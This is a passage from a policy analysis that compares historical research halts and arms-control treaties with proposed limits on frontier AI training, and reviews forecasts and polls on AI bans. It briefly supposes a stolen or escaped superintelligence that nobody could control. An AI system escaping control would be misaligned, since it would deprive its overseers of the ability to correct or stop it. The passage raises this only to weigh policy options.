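The 2025 suspension also extended well beyond viruses that might cause a pandemic. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended grants for tuberculosis research. NIH had flagged 172 more grants, on various diseases, for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, as a report on the Chinese site Huxiu notes, but the order covered any research that could both make a microbe resist drugs and have significant consequences for society. Twelve of the 22 grants fell into that category. The same report says that 40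 projects were to stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, federal agencies may no longer fund research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible microbe or the return of an extinct one. An independent body reviews projects close to this limit and recommends whether to fund them. If a funded project may have exceeded it, the scientist has to stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

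This resembles testing an AI model at checkpoints, and the definition is just as hard to write. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought officials meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

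The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). It does not bind companies that take no federal money, and its drafters concede that only a new statute could stop the research nationwide. A university with federal grants, though, must report such research to its main funding agency even when someone else pays for it. Little private money funds this work, so the gap may not matter much. Nearly all AI funding is private, so a rule based on federal grants would not cover any frontier developer.

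### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Governments passed criminal laws against cloning people. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in January 1998. A British court ruled in November 2001 that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, and Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks.

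Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created in any way other than by fertilisation. It applied to private clinics as well as universities. Prosecutors would have to prove only that a doctor had placed such an embryo in a woman, not what it could become or whether the doctor had been careful. A compute threshold for AI is nearly as clear, but unlike the definition of a cloned embryo, it becomes outdated as methods improve and the same capability takes less compute.

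The United States has no federal law against cloning people, although almost nobody in Congress defended the practice. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003 that would also have outlawed making cloned embryos for research, and the Senate did not pass them. The same dispute over research embryos prevented a United Nations treaty. France and Germany had proposed a convention against reproductive cloning alone, while the United States and others wanted to prohibit all human cloning. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China, which allowed research on cloned embryos, voted against it.

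A narrow prohibition with nearly universal support failed twice because its supporters attached it to a wider one. The Sanders–Casar bill runs a similar risk because it combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on most frontier training, and many people would accept the ban but not the pause.

No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, even in countries with no law against human cloning. But the halt has hardly been tested. Cloning animals often fails and can produce sick offspring, and infertile couples have safer alternatives, such as donated eggs and sperm. Few people would pay for a cloned child, so no company would lose a market by declining to make one.

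The gene-editing technique CRISPR made it cheap to change a chosen gene, and a change made in an embryo passes to later generations. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to use an edited embryo in a pregnancy until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two similar conditions for developing superintelligence.

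Congress acted more firmly the same month. A clinical trial of edited embryos in the United States needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, so Congress barred the agency from spending money to review applications, and it has kept renewing that clause in annual spending laws. Private companies cannot legally start a trial without the review, so the clause turned a licensing system into a ban. A future Congress could do the same to the licensing system in the Sanders–Casar bill by refusing to fund approvals.

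In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited the procedure but carried no criminal penalty. Investigators found that he had forged ethics documents and avoided supervision. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans but had not made them public, which is evidence against relying on insiders to report a secret training run.

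In March 2019 Berg and other scientists called in Nature for a global moratorium on using heritable editing in pregnancies. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific law against implanting edited embryos. The legislature then made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison from March 2021.

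Someone has broken the ban on heritable editing once, in a country where the penalty was vague, and governments responded by tightening the rules. The breach may have harmed three children, but it did not make further breaches easier or enforcement impossible, as a stolen or escaped superintelligence might. Most couples who fear passing on a disease lose little from the ban, because clinics can already test embryos and implant an unaffected one. Commercial pressure against the ban is growing, however. Preventive, an American company whose backers include Sam Altman, announced in 2025 that it had raised 30 million dollars to study whether heritable editing can be safe.

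### Mirror life

Most biological molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. Scientists could in principle build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems often fail to recognise mirror-image molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for nobody to create a mirror bacterium, and published a 299-page technical report on the danger. They estimated that the ability to build one was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* explains that two of the group, Kate Adamala and John Glass, started working towards a mirror cell around 2018, and now think the research should stop unless "compelling evidence" shows that mirror bacteria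 do not pose unacceptable risks. Their position places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as OpenAI's proposal for successive capability limits does.

Funders and governments have taken partial action against mirror life. The US policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. The report on Huxiu says that by September no government had passed a law against it and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was wise at this stage. A Russian-language news report says that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that the research organisation RAND published a strategy in July for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. British government advisers have said that a mirror structure might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect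 ordinary cells.

So far the halt seems to have held, but researchers are still years away from being able to break it, and they give up little by observing it. They can still make individual mirror molecules, which could become longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. AI models built for a single purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, are a partial counterpart to these molecules, but they would not replace the general agents that companies now sell.

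Mirror life is the case most like superintelligence in one respect, since scientists are trying to forbid something that does not exist because of what they argue it would do. Demonstrating the danger to sceptics would require creating the thing itself. But Adamala, Glass and their colleagues warned about mirror life before anyone had a product or a rival to worry about, whereas the largest AI companies already earn billions of dollars from the systems that would lead to superintelligence.

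A mirror organism is also easier to define than the steps towards it. Roberts reports in *Mirror Microbes* that Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist, points out that much of the enabling technology comes from people working on other things, and that the "default path" of progress leads closer to mirror life anyway. Regulators would eventually have to choose an intermediate step to forbid, perhaps a mirror version of the cell's machinery for making proteins, which would also be useful for making drugs. Sanders and Casar face the same choice with their "precursor characteristics", but companies already sell some of the precursors.

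## Treaties that banned or capped weapons

Most of the biologists who accepted a halt gave up little. Under a weapons treaty, governments give up something their armed forces may want, while a rival could be cheating. Two of the treaties below ban a whole kind of weapon, much as the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence. The other three allowed an activity up to a numerical limit, as a training threshold would.

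### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its 189 member states may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limit on stocks of bacteria. A stock is legal if its type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb, and the convention provides no inspectors to tell them apart. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council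 declined to investigate.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

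The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed this was a trick, and without inspections they could not verify that it wasn't.

Dando and Whitby (2025) review the attempt from 1994 to 2001 to add binding measures to the Biological Weapons Convention, an effort they supported from outside government. It failed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would probably raise the same objection about secrets if inspectors were to enter their data centres.

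The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required its members to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. In July 2023, after the United States destroyed the last declared weapons, OPCW (2023) confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. This took 26 years instead of the planned ten.

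Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention combines its ban with quantity thresholds. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. A factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain common chemicals must declare them, and above 200 tonnes it must also admit inspectors. Most of the chemical industry can therefore operate under light supervision.

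The inspectors have been much better at checking what states declare than at finding what they hide. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force used sarin and chlorine after joining. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member is publicly known to have done so. Inspectors under an agreement on AI training would likewise have an easier time checking registered data centres than finding hidden ones.

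Still, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have hidden a weapons programme close to the size of the Soviet biological one. Inspection is probably part of the reason. Chemical weapons had also become less useful, since trained troops with masks and suits can withstand them.

### Battleships after 1922

Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives the final caps as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A new ship could displace at most 35,000 tons, so the caps equaled 15, 9 and 5 ships of the maximum size, respectively. Guns could have a bore of at most 16 inches.

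These limits followed what the navies already had. The newest American and Japanese battleships carried 16-inch guns, and the negotiators bargained over individual ships. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, so the Americans finished two similar ships that were over 90% complete, and the British could build two new ones. Any training threshold would set off similar bargaining over models that companies had nearly finished. The treaty also led navies to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025).

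The signatories measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Designers could therefore leave some useful weight out of the count. Nobody inspected the ships, so governments relied on each other's declarations and on naval attachés, who could count battleships from a harbour much more easily than they could estimate their weight. Italy's *Zara* class cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Britain found out by luck, when one of them needed a dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936.

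Navies mostly found legal ways around the treaty. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and the maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns soon became the standard design. The United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the next war. A limit on pretraining might similarly push AI companies towards reinforcement learning, and the result might not be less dangerous.

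A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too and extended the halt on replacing battleships to 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so it built the *Mogami* class with smaller guns but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later. It fitted them after the treaties lapsed. A developer could likewise stop training a model just below a threshold and keep it, so that only a little more training would take it over.

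Japan's leaders came to see the ratio as an insult and a danger. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Within a year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Britain, the United States and France had signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan stayed out. Japan did, and they raised the limit. The Washington treaty's limits on battleships lasted nearly 15 years and ended when Japan openly left, which mattered much more than cheating on tonnage.

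### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest parallel to a capability threshold, because the United States and the Soviet Union each had to estimate from far away whether the other's tests exceeded the limit. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

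Accounts differ on how negotiators arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, repeats what a former American official told him in 1984. The American military wanted 600 kilotons, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his Soviet counterpart agreed on 200, and Nixon then insisted on 150. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the American disarmament agency recommended 75, Nixon offered 100, and Kissinger raised that to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Whichever is right, the limit came out of bargaining between departments. Van der Vink and Paine think it appealed mainly because it barely affected the American weapons programme.

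The limit did not take effect until spring 1976, and both countries used the delay to test above it. The United States tested warheads at two to seven times the limit and got enough data for its next generation of missiles. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976 in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. AI developers who had two years' notice of a threshold would have the same reason to train models above it before it took effect.

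Countries could also get around the limit by calling a weapons test peaceful. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out burning oil wells, and nobody could distinguish such a device from a weapon. A companion treaty therefore counted any explosion at a declared test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so nobody had to judge the intention behind it. The limit was 150 kilotons for each device in both cases. An AI agreement that exempted medical or safety research could similarly limit the exemption to registered data centres and give it its own cap.

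The long dispute was over how to measure yield. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. The American formula came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold, hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test there looked bigger than a Nevada test of equal yield. The possible error was known to be large, because in 1965 an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska had come out at 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula.

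American experts agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction, but to be cautious they adopted only about half the correction the data suggested. Soviet tests near the limit therefore kept looking like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adjusted the figures to avoid a confrontation. The seismological evidence favours the correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that, using the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded 150 kilotons. Paine worked for a group that wanted a complete test ban, but Ifft also writes that experts eventually accepted the lower estimates. He adds that nobody knows even now whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

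The mathematics of the dispute applies to AI tests as well. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. That sounds like an invitation to cheat, but a cheat cannot choose the error. A 200-kiloton test would have about one chance in five of looking legal, and five such tests would have about one chance in 2,600 of all looking legal. Combining independent methods also narrows the range. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor F is

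F = e^(ln K / √Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods gives 1.6 and combining three gives 1.5. Combining methods doesn't remove a bias that every measurement shares, such as the one from the Nevada formula. Likewise, running one AI benchmark five times with a weak harness would give five consistent underestimates.

The treaty provided for an exchange of data on past tests of known yield to correct the bias. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted the measurements. For 14 years the two countries observed the limit without starting the procedures for checking it. They had also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations.

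Access to test sites saved the treaty. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted foreign measurements there, and in 1988 each side measured one of the other's explosions. The Americans favoured a method that estimates yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Applied to the American test, it gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation. Soviet seismic instruments, which the US government had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140, the yield the Americans had planned. After new protocols on inspection, the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and within two years both countries had stopped testing.

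Van der Vink and Paine argue that much of the dispute over measurement was really about whether the United States should stop nuclear testing altogether. That seems right at least for the 1980s, when the Reagan administration opposed further limits and also rejected evidence that seismology could verify them. People who don't want any limit on AI could similarly dispute the accuracy of AI tests instead of arguing against a limit directly.

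### Iran's enrichment cap

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the European Union, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, power stations typically use 3% to 5%, and bombs use about 90%. Iran also agreed to limit its centrifuges, which enrich the uranium, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

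Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% comes early. By the standard formula for enrichment work, and assuming that 0.3% uranium-235 remains in the waste, uranium at Iran's cap of 3.67% has already had about 64% of the work needed to reach 90%. Uranium at 60% has had about 98%. The cap was reasonable only because the limits on the stockpile and centrifuges kept Iran about a year from enough material for a bomb, by American estimates. Anyone who sets a threshold on AI training also has to ask how quickly a developer could get from just below it to the dangerous level.

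While inspectors had access, they could easily measure enrichment, because a sample shows the level directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also had cameras and seals in place. It repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, though in 2016 Iran twice went slightly over a separate limit on heavy water and sent the excess abroad.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's cap on uranium enrichment for about another year, then exceeded it in steps and reached 60% in April 2021. Talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022. By late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, though building the weapon would have taken months or longer, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*.

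Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the agency's usual yardstick would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. An agreement on their return collapsed in November 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the first strikes, but by November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the stockpile was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 19 November, four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's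 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

The cap ended because a party it did not bind withdrew, and the inspections had been working until then. Later events also weaken the case for states restraining one another by sabotage, because the strikes damaged Iran's facilities but left outsiders knowing much less about its uranium. Iran now says its attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and a government asked to open its data centres could fear something similar.

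### How the precedents compare

The table compares these treaties with the halts on biological research. "Value" means what the parties thought they were giving up, and the entries are rough judgments.

| Precedent | Line easy to observe | Few actors | Military or commercial value | Substitute available | Inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, by type of experiment | No | Low at the time | Other experiments | None | No known breach; safety rules replaced it |
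| Gain-of-function funding pauses, 2014 and 2025 | No, it needed a forecast | Fairly few | Low | Partly | Through grants | Both overran; funding limits replaced them |
| Human cloning | Yes | No | Very low | Donated eggs and sperm | Little | No credible breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes | No | Low but rising | Embryo testing | Little | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Mirror life | Yes for the organism, no for the steps | Yes | Low so far | Single mirror molecules | None | Nobody can break it yet |
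| Biological weapons | No | No | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for some | None | In force; large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Declared stocks yes, hidden ones no | Few large stocks | Moderate, falling | Other weapons | Routine | Declared stocks destroyed; some later use |
| Battleships, 1922 | Number yes, tonnage no | Yes, five | High | Cruisers and carriers | None | Lasted to 1936; Japan left |
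| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Explosion yes, exact yield no | Yes, two | Low after the last large tests | Smaller tests | On site only from 1988 | Observed, as far as anyone knows |
| Iran's enrichment | Yes, with access | Yes | High | Uranium for power stations | Almost daily | Cap broken in 2019, after the US left |
| AI training threshold | Compute yes, with access; capability no | Yes | Very high | Existing and specialised models | None yet | |

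How much the parties valued what they gave up best separates the limits that held from those that collapsed. Where they gave up little, the limits mostly held even without inspectors, and one scientist committed the only known breach in the cloning and gene-editing cases. The battleship limits and the Iran deal restricted things that governments badly wanted, and both collapsed. The biological weapons ban is harder to place, because the United States thought such weapons were nearly useless and the Soviet Union did not.

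Having few actors seems to help states reach an agreement more than it helps them keep one. Five naval powers agreed on limits in three months, but one country's withdrawal was enough to end them. There has been no credible breach of the bans on human cloning, though many clinics could attempt it.

The two weapons bans offer a fairer test of inspection than the full column does, and the one with inspections has the better record. Across the column, the most closely inspected limit broke and several uninspected ones held, but negotiators demand inspectors where they expect cheating. Inspection cannot stop a government from leaving openly, which is how the battleship limits and the Iran deal ended.

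Substitutes make a limit easier to accept but also easier to defeat. Donated eggs and sperm reduce the demand for cloning without bringing anyone closer to it. Aircraft carriers gave navies another way to gain the power that limits on battleships were meant to restrain.

### Where a training threshold fits

Like battleships and Iranian enrichment, frontier AI training is valuable to those a threshold would restrict. Companies already earn billions from frontier models, and the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of national power. Inspectors with access could check a compute threshold, as they can an enrichment cap. A capability threshold is more like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, because experts would have to estimate whether a model exceeded it and politicians could dispute the estimates. As with chemical weapons, some sites would be registered and others hidden.

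The AI case has less in common with the research halts. AI researchers are among those asking for a limit, as biologists were, and some of them fear that the work would harm everyone, including whoever does it. But the biologists mostly asked for limits before their field had an industry.

If American and Chinese leaders came to think that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would see it less as a useful weapon, like a battleship, and more as a danger to its own maker, like a mirror bacterium. But one government's conviction that a weapon is not worth having does not show that its rival agrees. The Soviet Union secretly kept its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own.

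A training limit could also borrow some terms from these treaties. The battleship treaty of 1936 let its members relax a limit if an outsider refused it, which removed one reason to quit. Allowing a few slight overshoots, as the nuclear test treaty did, might prevent accusations over measurement errors. Two years' notice of withdrawal was useful when a battleship took several years to build, but a developer with enough chips could cross a training threshold within weeks, so notice would have to work differently.

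### How far the cases can support a forecast

The table describes only ten cases by six features, so a pattern in it could arise by chance. The cases are also not independent. Biologists involved in later halts looked back to Asilomar, and the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew how the Biological Weapons Convention had failed.

The recorded outcomes also depend on the date of the assessment. In 1978 the biological weapons ban would have counted as a success, and in 1985 many Americans would have said Moscow was breaking the nuclear test limit. Later evidence reversed both judgments. A ban is still counted as a success if violations of it have not been discovered.

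It is also unclear how much the limits achieved. Human cloning might not have happened even without them. A weapon that a government decided not to build leaves little trace, so a treaty's successes are harder to see than its failures. The battleship treaty stopped an expensive race for more than a decade, though it can look like a failure because war followed. Someone who wants to pause AI only until researchers solve a particular safety problem might be content with 15 years.

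The list also omits limits that governments discussed but never agreed on, so it makes agreement look easier to reach than it has been. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with inspections and penalties that no veto could block. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

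## Forecasts of adoption

The precedents are too few and too varied to give a probability that anyone will limit AI training, but several websites publish probabilities for related events. Metaculus combines its users' estimates. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a chance of about 13%. Manifold is similar but uses play money. The figures below predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so they don't reflect that summer's incidents or the November election.

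### A pause by a company

Metaculus asked in 2024 whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic would announce that they were pausing all "training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, before 2026". In June 2025, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. That February, the price among 59 traders had been 4% on Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training*, a market on the same question. A pause of any length would have counted, but no company seems to have announced one in time.

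Kalshi's contract on a pause before 2027 stood at 13% on 8 June 2026, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Under Kalshi's full terms, it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons. OpenAI's two-week halt on some reinforcement learning that summer seems to meet those terms. According to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, one user had already complained that companies routinely pause development over safety concerns.

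OpenAI's halt probably would not have counted under the Metaculus question, because it covered one kind of training on certain models, not every training run above a given size. Much of the gap between the 2.5% and 13% forecasts may therefore come from how the questions are worded. Neither question is about a lasting limit on capability.

### A law in the United States

Kalshi also sold a contract on AI regulation becoming law in 2026. It stood at 32% on 15 March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and at 17% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Polymarket's similar contract stood at 27% on 12 May, according to BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and had attracted 597 traders by 11 June, according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. Both contracts would pay out if Congress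 limited how companies train models, but also if it only stopped companies from using them for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers.

Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* has a narrower option, "Restrictions on AI models above a certain size or amount of compute", which Congress would have to pass before 3 January 2027. A copy of the page shows it at 13% among 18 traders in April 2025, and by February 2026 it was at 26%. The later figure looks too high. The same traders gave 32% to limits on training with copyrighted material. Kalshi's contract would cover both kinds of law and several others, yet its price a month later was also 32%. These figures are consistent only if nearly every law that limited the size of models also dealt with copyright.

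In September 2025, a list of questions beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) showed a 35% chance of a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating safety checks for AI models" before 20 January 2029, apparently from 104 forecasters. In February 2026, a similar list beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed a 24% chance of a US ban on AI research by the end of 2037 and a 16% chance of a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027. The lists do not include the questions' full terms, so it is unclear what would count as a ban on AI research.

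These prices deserve limited trust. Kalshi claims that events it prices at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time, but Boston 25 News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) notes that prediction markets heavily favoured a losing candidate in Wisconsin's primary for governor. Markets on AI law also attract far less money than election markets. ClearMarket's copy shows $31 of trading in a day on Kalshi's AI regulation contract, so one person could have moved the price.

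### What the wording decides

A newspaper might describe quite different laws as limits on AI training. A ban on superintelligence would probably satisfy Kalshi's regulation contract, which covers laws that forbid the creation of products using large language models, even if the ban stopped nothing that companies were then building. A permit system for large training runs would have counted as a "moratorium" under Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, even if officials granted every permit. That question had 80 traders and resolved No in January 2025, according to a later copy of the Manifold page.

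A 90-day wait before a company uses a new model in AI research would not restrict training, but traders could argue that it met Kalshi's terms because it would prevent one use of the model. The wait would not count as a mandatory safety check under the Metaculus question, but a permit that required the developer to pass tests would.

In May 2026, 34 traders on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* put the probability at 26%. The question also covered executive orders, but a statute or order had to impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company. Trump's June order probably does not count, because it asked only for voluntary access.

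"Moratorium" is an especially ambiguous word in these forecasts. Around 1 June a Polymarket contract on an AI data centre moratorium was at roughly 93%, and MEXC took this to mean that traders expected Washington to act. But under the terms in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, a law that suspends approvals "anywhere in the United States" counts, so a single state's law could be enough. In the Metaculus question on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the "AI moratorium" was a proposed pause on state regulation of AI, which is almost the opposite of a pause on AI.

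### A treaty, and the missing questions

A 2026 Manifold question covers the chance of an international moratorium on frontier AI before 1 January 2034. To count, a formal agreement or coordinated policy must halt training or deployment beyond a threshold, with serious enforcement. In March the probability was 23%, but only nine people had traded. In February 2025, the probability on Manifold of an international pause being in effect on 1 January 2028 was 5%.

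Traders have little reason to correct a price on an event so far away. Someone on a real-money market who was certain that no moratorium would happen could buy a "no" contract for 77 cents and collect a dollar in 2034, a return of about 3.4% a year, which a savings account might match.

None of these questions covers a training limit imposed by the EU, the UK or China, and a probability for the United States is weak evidence of whether they will adopt one.

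### Expert panels and scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and experienced forecasters, is better known for estimating the risk of catastrophe and when advanced AI will arrive than for forecasting a ban. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute combined probabilities with scenarios in a workshop called AI Pathways. They described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI improved and how far companies and countries cooperated, and asked experts which developments would lead to each. This helps in working out what a training limit depends on, but the workshop aimed to find the most effective actions, not to estimate the odds of a ban.

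Scenario writers give a sequence of events instead of a number. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small committee of officials and company leaders decides whether to slow down the leading company, and the scenario has a separate ending for each decision. Congress does not pass a ban in either ending. The scenario makes a government order to a single company look easier than a statute, which fits how the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

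### What polls show about a ban

In the main poll on the Sanders–Casar bill, 68% of respondents were in favour and 25% against. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and released the result on 9 September 2026, Common Dreams reported. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. But respondents judged the permanent ban and the temporary pause together, so the poll didn't measure how many wanted only one of them.

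In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. The institute, which publishes research on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose a ban and 66% chose the standards.

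In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is close to what the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, particularly when no drawbacks are mentioned. Still, voters seem to prefer a conditional limit to a ban, and a ban to no restriction.

Other polls have similar results. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points, very few wanted to stop AI completely and many more wanted to slow it down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*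 (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

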